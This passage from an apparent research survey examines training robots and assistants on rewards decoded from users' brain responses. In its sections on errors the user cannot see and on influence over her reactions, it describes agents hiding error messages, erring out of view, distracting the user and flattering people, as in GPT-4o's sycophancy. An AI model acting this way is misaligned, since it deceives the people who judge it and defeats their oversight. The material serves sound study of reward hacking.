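Rewarding the agent at every step can encourage it to waste time. In Kim's thesis, the neural part of the simulated arm's reward was 1 − p at each step, which is never negative. Suppose p averages 0.2 while the arm does nothing objectionable, success adds a bonus of 10, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps. The table compares an arm that delivers the can at step 20 with one that hovers harmlessly until time runs out.

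| Reward per step | When the attempt ends | Delivers at step 20 | Hovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p = 0.8 | On success | 16 + 10 = 26 | 80 |
| 1 − p = 0.8 | Always after 100 steps | 80 + 10 = 90 | 80 |
| 0.5 − p = 0.3 | On success | 6 + 10 = 16 | 30 |
| 0.5 − p = 0.3 | Always after 100 steps | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 |

If success ends the attempt, an arm that hovers receives about three times as much reward under the first formula as one that delivers the can. If every attempt lasts 100 steps, the arm keeps collecting the neural reward after delivering the can, so success adds its full bonus. The thesis reports 1,000 steps per attempt and 150,000 steps for 150 attempts, so apparently the attempts had a fixed length and hovering gained nothing.

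Centring the reward at 0.5 reduces the incentive to hover but removes it only if p averages exactly 0.5 during harmless movement. If p averages more than that, every step lowers the arm's total reward, and the arm may learn to end the attempt quickly, even by failing. The later simulation by Kim and colleagues used the centred formula. They suggest that caution explains the low success and few collisions at the heaviest neural weight, but if success ended the attempts, hovering could explain these results just as well.

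### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Adding rewards to help an agent learn is called reward shaping, and it has sometimes produced unintended behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. They begin with a potential, Φ(s), which scores how promising a situation is, and reward only changes in it:

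F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the arm's distance from the can in centimetres. Moving from 30 centimetres away to 10 earns 20, moving back costs 20, and hovering earns nothing. Over an attempt of T steps, the payments cancel except at the two ends:

Total = γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

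If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, every policy receives the same total added reward from a given starting point, so the best policy stays the best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this condition is necessary when attempts have limited length, and that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy unless designers know more about the task.

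A reward decoded from brain responses need not be potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes rewarding how good the current state is from rewarding improvement, and a reward of 1 − p does the first. If the arm swings towards a bottle and back, a potential-based reward totals zero (with γ at 1), whereas 1 − p totals 1.6 if p is 0.2 at each of the two steps. A potential also depends only on the state, but the user's response may depend on what the arm usually does.

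Designers could predict the decoded response from the situation and use the prediction as a potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a method with a similar aim, *dynamic potential-based advice*, which learns a changing potential from whatever reward an expert supplies. The mathematical guarantees may not fully hold in real training systems, though. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees hold in systems with features like stored past experience, which Kim's arm also used.

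The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy also limits what the brain signal can teach. If the task reward covers only delivery and collisions, the signal could help the arm find the best policy under that reward sooner, but it could not make a wider path around the heirloom the best one. Designers who want the signal to teach a personal preference have to let it change the best policy, and then the guarantee no longer protects them from the signal's mistakes.

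### Errors that the user cannot see

A brain can respond only to what the person perceives. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same limitation in people who judge an AI system from incomplete evidence. In its example, an assistant installs software and a person evaluates it from a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log shows no error, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried that part of the installation. Someone who isn't suspicious enough will prefer logs with hidden errors, and the assistant will learn through training to hide errors.

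Their main theorem compares the policy that looks best to the person with the policy that is best. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the person's overestimate minus her underestimate. If a policy looks better than the best one but is worse, the person must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than she does the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices something of value to make a good impression. In another of their examples, the assistant fills the log with details to prove that an installation succeeded, although the person would rather not read them.

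The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person and that the person compares whole attempts, but the danger doesn't depend on either assumption. Suppose the robot knocks something over in 10 per cent of attempts on an open path, always in view. On a path behind the user's laptop it does so in 20 per cent of attempts, but she sees only a quarter of these errors, or 5 per cent of attempts. The decoder from earlier raises alarms on 26 per cent of attempts on the open path and 23 per cent on the hidden one, so the robot learns to work behind the laptop, where it knocks things over twice as often. To avoid unwarranted alarms, it might also pause before every object to show the user that it has noticed the object, which would slow the task.

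### Influence on the user's reactions

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with how the reward is produced. Skalse and colleagues call this reward tampering, a special case of reward hacking, and give as examples an agent corrupting its sensors or the memory that stores its reward. When the reward comes from neural feedback, the user is part of the process that produces it.

The user's attention is the easiest part to influence. When she is looking away, an error triggers an alarm no more often than a correct movement does. A robot that errs in 30 per cent of its movements can cut its alarm rate from 38 to 20 per cent by working only while she isn't watching. If humming drew her eyes away from the gripper, training could reinforce humming. Moving so slowly that no single moment looks like a mistake might also lower the alarm rate.

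The agent could also change what the user expects. A robot that began with very bad service might later get a good response to mediocre service, as the virtual dogs did. Training could produce this strategy only if it counted rewards far enough into the future and ran long enough with the same user, so the strategy is less likely to appear in a one-hour experiment than in a machine someone lives with for years.

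### What experiments with neural reward have shown

Several of these failures follow from a proof or simple arithmetic, but only under particular assumptions, so showing that they occur with neural reward requires separate evidence.

| Possible effect | When theory predicts it | Evidence with neural reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random decoding mistakes slow learning without changing the ranking | If the mistakes don't depend on the action | Agents have learned from imperfect decoders, including Kim's, which were mostly 70–90% accurate |
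| A familiar wrong action beats an unfamiliar right one | If surprise adds more to the response than a missed goal does | The training experiments did not test it |
| Habituation raises the reward | If the response shrinks as the user comes to expect an action | It could not appear in Kim's simulation, which replayed old recordings through a fixed decoder |
| The agent delays | If harmless steps earn reward and success ends the attempt | One result of Kim and colleagues fits, but so does their explanation |
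| The agent learns to make errors out of sight | If unseen errors trigger fewer alarms | The training experiments did not test it |
| The agent influences the user | If its actions can alter her attention or expectations | Impossible with replayed recordings, and the live experiments did not test it |

Researchers have seen reward hacking with other kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated robot that learned from human judgements to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which the model that supplied its reward wrongly rewarded. Consumer products tuned to people's reactions have also had failures. No such cases have appeared in neural experiments, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the agents had few possible actions or trained only briefly, and the simulated arm had no live observer to fool.

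### Remedies and their limits

The most common safeguard is to combine the neural reward with a task reward, as both of Kim's simulations did. If a robot loses enough points for collisions measured by its own sensors, it cannot gain by colliding behind a laptop. But designers can only include what they know how to measure, so the task reward does not protect the things users want that are hard to write down, which are partly why designers turned to brain signals.

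Designers can also give less weight to uncertain readings. The centred formula is a simple way to do this, because a p of 0.5 adds nothing to the reward. This helps with noise, but a decoder can assign a 95 per cent probability that a response occurred when the response reflected only surprise.

A more ambitious approach is to model what the user could see and expect. In the invented example, a robot that could identify which of its actions were unexpected could subtract 0.4 from p for those actions and recover the right ranking. Lang and colleagues tested a related idea in four small simulated cases. They gave the training system the exact beliefs of a synthetic person, although nobody knows a real user's beliefs that precisely. Training with this information found the best policy in three cases, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck,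 because the feedback in that case fitted more than one objective. They suggest that agents should act conservatively when such ambiguity remains, but leave this to future research.

Another option is to limit how far training may go. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy:

True improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The last term, χ², measures how much the new policy's distribution of time among situations and actions differs from the base policy's. If the new policy drops the situations and actions that took up half of the base policy's time and doubles its time on each of the others, χ² is 1. With r at 0.6, the proxy reward then has to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees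 any true improvement. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy does something the base policy never did.

In practice, they subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy. One of their simulations controls insulin doses for people with diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72,600 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599,000 |
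| Proxy with a penalty for different dosing decisions | −74,800 |
| Proxy with a penalty for reaching different situations | −47,600 |
| True reward | −43,400 |

Penalising decisions that differed from the base policy's prevented most of the damage, but the result was still no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at every step can add up to dangerous glucose levels. A robot arm could likewise drift towards a glass through many small changes. The penalised results also use the best penalty strength that the researchers tried. That strength is easy to choose in a simulation where the true reward is available, but the designer of a neural interface doesn't have the true reward. The method also needs an acceptable base policy, so it is better suited to a robot that already works safely than to one that starts by acting at random.

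Quantilizers, which Skalse's and Laidlaw's groups both list as an alternative, limit optimisation more directly. The agent picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of the actions its base policy might take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. This makes it less likely to choose a rare action that the decoded reward wrongly scores highly, but the agent performs somewhat worse when the decoded reward is right.

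The remaining safeguard is to ask the user. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a policy before using it, and Lang and colleagues suggest combining low-effort judgements from partial evidence with some higher-effort ones from full evidence. For the robot, that could mean playing back a recording from behind the laptop and asking the user whether she minds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's feedback to correct the proxy itself. It proves that, under its assumptions, an agent optimising the corrected reward does no worse than a reference policy.

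Checking takes effort, and a few checks can't rule out rare problems. If the user would object to one movement in ten, there is about a 4 per cent chance that she would object to none of 30 randomly chosen movements. If she would object to one in a hundred, the chance is 74 per cent.

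## Evidence from products tuned to users' reactions

No company appears to have deployed a product that learns from its users' brain responses to its mistakes. The closest offers come from suppliers such as Zander Labs, a Dutch-German company. Its page for AI developers, *Aligned Machines*, advertises "reward and correction signals" taken from the brain activity of people who operate robots. In a 2026 company announcement, the chief executive called the technology "not an end product but a building block".

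*Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) describes an ongoing trial of this technology in a California warehouse, where a worker pulls blocks from a Jenga tower while a headset films what he sees and records his EEG. Encord, which produces training data for robots, will test whether labels from the EEG improve its customers' models before deciding whether to expand the project. The worker does the task himself, so the recordings would mostly capture responses to his own slips.

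Neurable trains its software for consumer EEG devices on recordings from people wearing headphones in daily life. Inc. Russia reports that the software estimates concentration, fatigue and mental load. It learns to recognise these states, but it doesn't choose actions and then use the wearer's response as a reward.

The nearest field evidence comes from products that companies tune to clicks, viewing time and quick ratings. It shows what can happen when a company optimises for people's reactions, but it is evidence by analogy, because those reactions differ from brain responses in ways that affect what a system would learn.

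### What Twitter users read and what they said they wanted

In 2023 Twitter (now X) ordered each user's timeline using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, retweeting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted.

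The researchers recruited 806 people through an online work platform over two weeks in February 2023. Participants were adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each person, and hid them during collection. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

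Participants then judged both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they described the emotions of its author and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table gives the main differences between the sets in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the judgements of chronological tweets varied.

| What participants judged | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
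|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards a rival political group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the rival political group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

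The ranking therefore did slightly better than chronological order overall and slightly worse for political tweets. If the answers followed a bell curve, a ranked political tweet would score higher than a chronological one in about 45 of 100 random pairings, where 50 would mean no difference. The increase in anger was much larger.

Randomised experiments inside Twitter had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. A user might stop at an angry post about the other party, read the replies for two minutes, and still say when asked that she would rather not see more posts like it. The ranking learns mostly from her stopping to read. Some researchers explain such gaps between behaviour and stated preference with models that separate impulsive from considered choice.

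The audit doesn't measure this gap directly, because the researchers compared participants' answers with a ranking that predicted their reactions and did not record how they reacted to the tweets in the survey. The ranked timeline could also include tweets from accounts a participant didn't follow, and people may want fewer political tweets from strangers for reasons unrelated to anger. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, also found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. Their finding makes the effect on content more credible, but it can't show whether users wanted that effect.

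Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. This made the timeline less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Sorting by what participants said they wanted may therefore also have shielded them from disagreement.

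### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

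According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score the model's responses during training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful signal can still favour flattery if it is given enough weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 40 per cent of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.62. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, even though the ratings may still be accurate for most other answers.

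OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by measures that included the same thumbs ratings. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

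A thumbs rating is explicit feedback, but it is quick, and a user may give it before checking the answer or acting on it. The episode is therefore evidence about quick approval, whether or not people intend to give it. It is weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no measurements of the effect, and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

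### How training on approval can favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a more general explanation, proving that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers the model gives before training.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to someone who has made a false claim, and 30 of them agree with her, including four of the ten that score highest. Training the model to imitate those ten will make it agree more often, from 30 per cent of the time towards 40, even though most of the ten correct her. The answers that agree might also score lower on average than those that correct her, since the other 26 could score badly.

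The same could happen with a robot. Its hesitant movements might get poor decoded rewards on average, while a few that are too slow to trigger any response get the highest rewards. Training could then favour slowness, which a designer who checked only the average would not expect.

The theorem gives a condition under which approval training goes wrong, but not how often real products meet it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested a related kind of training. It compared models before and after they were tuned for a warmer style, without using user ratings as the reward. The tuning raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by about 11 points when the user's message also stated a belief.

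The extra 3.4 points suggest that warmth made the models more willing to agree with the user. Most of the increase appeared even when the user stated no belief, so agreement explains only part of it. The experiment also shows that a model can become more sycophantic without any approval signal, which is another reason to be careful about blaming the thumbs ratings for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

*Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for users' well-being and calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. The theorem supports a narrower claim, because the outcome depends on which answers people reward most.

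### How clicks and ratings differ from brain responses

| | Clicks and viewing time | Thumbs ratings | Error-related brain responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person withhold it? | Partly, by scrolling past | Yes, by not rating | Hardly, while she wears the cap and watches |
| What triggers it? | Anything that holds her attention | Her impression of an answer | A missed goal, a surprise or both |
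| How fast does it arise? | Within seconds or minutes | After she has seen the answer | Mostly within about 0.6 seconds |
| Can a system learn to provoke or avoid it? | Yes, ranking systems do so on a large scale | Probably, as with GPT-4o | Yes in small tasks, but nobody has tested whether it learns harmful ways of doing so |

A Twitter user who notices that angry posts hold her attention can decide to scroll past them, but a person in an EEG cap can't easily choose which movements her brain responds to, though she can look away or take the cap off. Zander Labs presents this as a benefit because its equipment needs no active input. It does avoid one weakness of ratings, which come only from people who bother to press a button. But a user who is trying to get used to a robot arm passing close to her glass can stop herself from pressing a button more easily than she can stop her brain from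 responding.

Viewing time and error responses also have different triggers. A tweet can hold someone's attention because it is funny, useful or infuriating, and the time she spends on it looks much the same in each case. Error responses have a narrower range of causes, so they may follow a person's goals more closely than viewing time does. Laboratory experiments have not separated the causes of error responses well enough to show how much more closely.

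The speed of a brain response matters mainly because it leaves the user little time to find things out. Within half a second, she can see that the robot's arm is heading for the wrong cup, but she can't yet know whether a longer route prevented a spill or whether the robot brought the right medicine. A thumbs rating could reflect such facts, but OpenAI's experience suggests that people often rate answers without knowing them.

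Systems can already learn to obtain better brain responses. The cursor in the experiment by Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) did so by moving towards the target, as its designers hoped. A system might find other ways if it could test thousands of actions on a model of the user's brain. *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* (Dolan, 2026) describes software that predicts the EEG response to a picture or a text. The software only makes predictions, but a designer could use a similar model to search for images that provoke or avoid a given response without recording anyone. The results on real people would depend on how accurate the model is for the unusual images that such a search tends to find.

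### Which lessons apply to neural training

OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then took good ratings as evidence that the update was an improvement. The same mistake is possible with any training signal. Researchers using neural signals would repeat it if they trained a robot to reduce decoded errors and then reported fewer decoded errors as their result. Batzianoulis and colleagues avoided this by counting joystick releases instead.

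The Twitter audit gives a reason to report results separately for different kinds of behaviour. Users got slightly more of what they wanted overall, which hid a loss on political tweets. A household robot could likewise get better at fetching and carrying but worse at handling the few objects its user cares about most.

Platforms also have some experience combining reactions with direct questions. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use these predictions in their rankings, and that doing so can keep more users on the platform. A robot could ask its user a few questions each week and use her answers to correct the neural reward. The platforms' results make this worth trying, but they don't show how many questions a robot would need.

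It is much harder to infer from these products which way a robot's policy would drift. Twitter ranks posts to increase reactions, so its ranking can favor posts that make people angry. A robot trained on error responses learns to avoid causing them, so it seems more likely to become predictable or unobtrusive than provocative. GPT-4o is the closer parallel, since a model can avoid a thumbs-down by agreeing with the user.

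We don't yet know whether training an assistant on brain responses would also favour agreement. Suppose a user tells an assistant that her train leaves at six, and it correctly replies that the train leaves at five. The correction is unexpected and unwelcome, so it might trigger an error response even though it helps her catch the train, or her brain might respond to it as useful information. An experiment could present true corrections and false agreement equally often and compare the brain responses to each. Researchers could then train an assistant on the decoded responses and count how often it corrects people.

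A blind comparison of robots trained with and without EEG would need roughly 240 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as small as the 0.18 the audit found for political tweets. This estimate assumes that each person contributes one comparison and that the comparisons vary by about one standard deviation. Many comparisons per person would reduce the number, but the gesture experiments, with seven or eight participants each, could easily have missed such a gap.

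## Arguments over whether a momentary reaction can stand for a person's values

Even with a decoder that detected every error response and raised no false alarms, a robot would still be learning from reactions that last less than a second. Its designers would have to decide how much such reactions reveal about what a person values.

A woman recovering from a stroke might use a rehabilitation robot that guides her weak arm through a difficult reach forty times a day. She winces at many of the repetitions, and her brain responds negatively to them, but she wants the robot to continue because she hopes to dress herself again by spring. A robot that learned only from her brain responses would make the exercise easier, which would probably slow her recovery.

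### What supporters see in neural feedback

People's deliberate answers can change for trivial reasons, which is one reason to look beyond them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. It also describes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. People may also give a polite answer, or the one they think a researcher wants. An automatic brain response is much harder to adjust in this way.

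Neural feedback also lets a person do something else while giving it. Poole and Lee point out that someone could demonstrate a task to a robot while her brain responses marked her own slips, so that the robot would not copy them. Rating her own performance while doing the task would be extremely difficult. An error response also follows its cause after a fairly constant delay, which makes it easier to work out what the person was responding to.

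Poole and Lee consider the evidence inconclusive on whether neural feedback is faster to collect than explicit feedback. They note that EEG equipment takes time to set up and needs frequent attention in long sessions. The session as a whole therefore takes effort from the user, even though a single judgement may take none.

The argument is most persuasive for people who cannot speak or press a button, since they may have no other way to correct a machine. Poole and Lee describe a method by Luo and colleagues that might suit such people, although it was meant for more general use. Participants watched two clips of an agent's behaviour and silently decided which was better. The program then picked one at random, and an error response counted as a sign that it had picked the wrong one. The decoder was right 67 per cent of the time on average, but for most participants the agents learned almost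 as well from it as from explicit choices. If the decoder's mistakes were independent, asking nine times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 86 per cent.

In this method, the participant decides before the brain response occurs, so the response conveys her answer to a question. Learning from such answers is easier to defend than learning from whatever reactions a robot provokes.

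### A proposal to train large models on brain data

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, January 2026) extends the idea from robots to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It proposes training them directly on human brain data. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne.

Donoso starts from the premise that text, speech and ratings all come from the brain but contain only part of the information in its activity. Donoso writes A for a person's observable actions, B for her brain activity and B* for an approximate recording of that activity. The central hypothesis is that B* includes information about B that is missing from A. When someone rates a chatbot's answer, for example, a recording might also show how confident she was, how much effort the judgement took and whether the answer surprised her.

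The proposal's method for aligning models, "reinforcement learning from human brain", adds one term to the usual objective of RLHF:

objective = r + α × B_valuation − β × (departure from a reference model)

Here r is the reward predicted from people's stated preferences, B_valuation is a signal from brain areas involved in valuing things, and α is its weight. The last term penalizes large departures from a reference version of the model. The brain signal would be used alongside ratings. Donoso argues that it would reveal processes behind how people express their values, and that the automatic processes offer "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that distinguishes them from ratings.

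Brain recordings plausibly contain information that ratings lack, but it may not be about values. If the valuation signal were stronger for flattery than for correction, giving it too much weight could favour flattery, as the thumbs ratings may have done for GPT-4o. The signal changes which answer scores higher only if it disagrees with the rating. Designers then need a reason to trust it over the person's stated judgement, which the formula does not supply.

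Donoso also suggests using confidence signals to give more weight to ratings that people were sure about. This seems safer because the person's own judgement still determines which answer is better.

Evidence about ErrPs does not test the proposal directly. Some of the areas Donoso lists, such as the ventral striatum, lie deep in the brain, where researchers usually need fMRI to measure activity. Donoso also expects training to tolerate noisy recordings because it can use statistics from groups of people. A model trained that way would learn much more about what people's responses have in common than about any one person's values.

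### What a wince leaves out

The stroke patient may wince because she is in pain, frustrated with her arm, startled by a jerk of the motor or bored. She might need a doctor if she is in pain, encouragement if she is frustrated or a smoother motor if the jerk startled her, but a robot that received only a lower reward could not tell which.

She is also reacting to the repetition she has just done, while her goal is months away. No single reach brings her noticeably closer to dressing herself, so she may have no positive response to offset the discomfort.

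The user may also be reacting to a false belief. If she thinks the stretching is damaging her elbow, she may react strongly to a safe movement, and the reaction may fade once a physiotherapist explains that the movement is safe. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because she may not react to a movement that feels fine but is straining her shoulder.

Finally, she may reject her reaction as a guide to what she wants. If she discovered that the robot had been going easy on her because she winced, she would probably be annoyed. She would admit that the exercise was unpleasant but object that the robot had treated her discomfort as a decision. Neural feedback may be hard to fake, but here it would show only that she was uncomfortable.

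If she says every week that she wants the hard exercise but reacts badly to it for a year, supporters can reasonably reply that she may be saying so out of duty or to please her family. Her reactions would then be evidence that her stated preference needs another look. This is a good reason for the robot or a therapist to ask her about it, but a weaker reason to change the exercise without asking.

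### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A robot might instead try to infer what she wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she does in every situation:

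p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose the patient always stops the exercise after 25 of the 40 repetitions. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To recover, despite the discomfort | She gives in to discomfort |
| To be comfortable after a fair amount of exercise | She does exactly what she wants |
| To recover as little as possible | She works against her own aim, and so does 25 repetitions |
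| Nothing in particular | She would do 25 repetitions whatever she wanted |

The last two are absurd, but behaviour alone does not rule them out. For any reward, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She does this whatever she wants" needs little more than a description of what she does, whereas a believable explanation has to specify how strongly discomfort, tiredness and habit affect her in each situation. They also show that reversing both the reward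 and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length, so comparing simplicity cannot distinguish a want from its opposite. They conjecture that believable explanations are longer, and argue for this without proving it.

The observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. People use them constantly. A physiotherapist, for example, assumes that patients want to recover and that tired people give up early, so she picks the first explanation in the table without considering the third. She may be right, but the theorem shows that her conclusion depends on those assumptions as well as on what she saw.

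### Whether brain data supply the missing assumption

The theorem concerns behaviour, so brain recordings might seem to avoid the problem it describes. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann partly supports this. Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing as if his cards were very strong. Alice calls instead of folding, and she could have either of two opposite aims. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

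Anyone who could read Alice's decision process as a computer program could tell whether she wants to win or lose. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But the reader has to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her chance of winning, and quantities in the human brain aren't labelled.

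Researchers still disagree about how to label error responses. They often study the question by recording EEG while people win and lose money, assuming that people prefer to win. That normative assumption is sensible, but it comes from the researchers, not from the EEG. No equally obvious assumption settles whether the stroke patient's discomfort matters more than her recovery.

Brain data are therefore another observation. If researchers have good evidence about what the signal means, it may rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot. Without that evidence, an observer could still invent a planner that turns any want into both the observed actions and the observed brain responses. Even if a recording clearly showed both the patient's discomfort and her wish to recover, someone would still have to decide which should guide the robot.

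### Impulse and considered choice

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan examine a similar conflict on media platforms. In their model, users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose on impulse can differ from what they want on reflection. The platform's goal is to make users better off, but it can observe only their engagement.

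In a simplified, invented example, a woman decides each evening, after some thought, whether to open an app, but impulse determines how long she stays. The first ten minutes are worth 10 points to her, and each further minute subtracts half a point.

| Minutes on the app | Value to her | Her considered decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | Keep using it |
| 29 | 0.5 | Keep using it |
| 31 | −0.5 | Delete it |

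If the platform makes the app harder to put down, her time on it rises from 20 minutes to 29, but its value to her almost disappears. If the app becomes slightly harder still to put down, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces both long sessions with little benefit and engagement that rises steadily until users suddenly leave. More engagement can also make users happier, depending on how the content changes. If the platform had made the first ten minutes more worthwhile, she might have stayed longer and benefited more.

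The model suggests one way a ranking tuned to engagement could favour political tweets that people said they did not want. It also suggests that the rehabilitation robot would detect fewer negative responses each time it eased the exercise, which would look like steady improvement to its designers. The patient might put up with this for weeks, then notice that her arm was no better and stop using the robot.

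A fast response can still agree with considered choice. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup, the user's immediate reaction and her later judgement will usually match. Designers need to know when the two differ, and they cannot learn that from the fast response alone.

### Treating the response as one piece of evidence

A robot does not have to accept a reaction at face value or ignore it. It can treat the reaction as evidence and consider how it might have arisen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a general way to do this for many kinds of human behaviour. The robot works out what options the person had and what each would have meant for its own movement. It then assumes that she is more likely to choose a better option:

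P(choice) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1 point, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and about 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that she probably preferred that it stay still rather than do whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a comparison too, meaning that the robot did worse than the person expected, though not necessarily badly.

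This formula does not describe error responses well, because an error response is not a choice between options. Designers can keep the general approach but replace the formula with a model of when error responses occur, though the conclusion then depends heavily on that model.

Suppose the stroke patient has told the robot to keep going, so the robot initially assigns only a 30 per cent probability (an invented figure) to her wanting an easier exercise. It then detects a negative brain response. Under a "disapproval" model, such responses are common when she wants an easier exercise and rare when she doesn't. Under an "effort" model, hard work often produces them whatever she wants.

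| | Disapproval model | Effort model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a response if she wants it easier | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a response if she wants to continue | 20% | 70% |
| **Probability that she wants it easier:** | | |
| Before any response | 30% | 30% |
| After one response | 63% | 33% |
| After three responses | 96% | 39% |
| After one response, if she leaves the stop button alone | 36% | 14% |

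By Bayes' rule, the disapproval model gives 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63 after one response. The effort model uses 0.7 instead of 0.2, which gives 0.33. A robot using the disapproval model would make the exercise easier, while one using the effort model would continue.

More responses make the disagreement worse. If the effort model is correct, a robot using the disapproval model becomes almost certain of a false conclusion after three repetitions. This calculation treats the responses as independent, but real ones may share a cause such as tiredness, so the robot should be less confident. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

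The last row shows the value of combining different kinds of evidence. It assumes that she would leave the button alone 90 per cent of the time if she wanted to continue, but only 30 per cent if she wanted an easier exercise. Both models then favour continuing. Jeon and colleagues make the related point that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is itself informative, because they could have given another kind.

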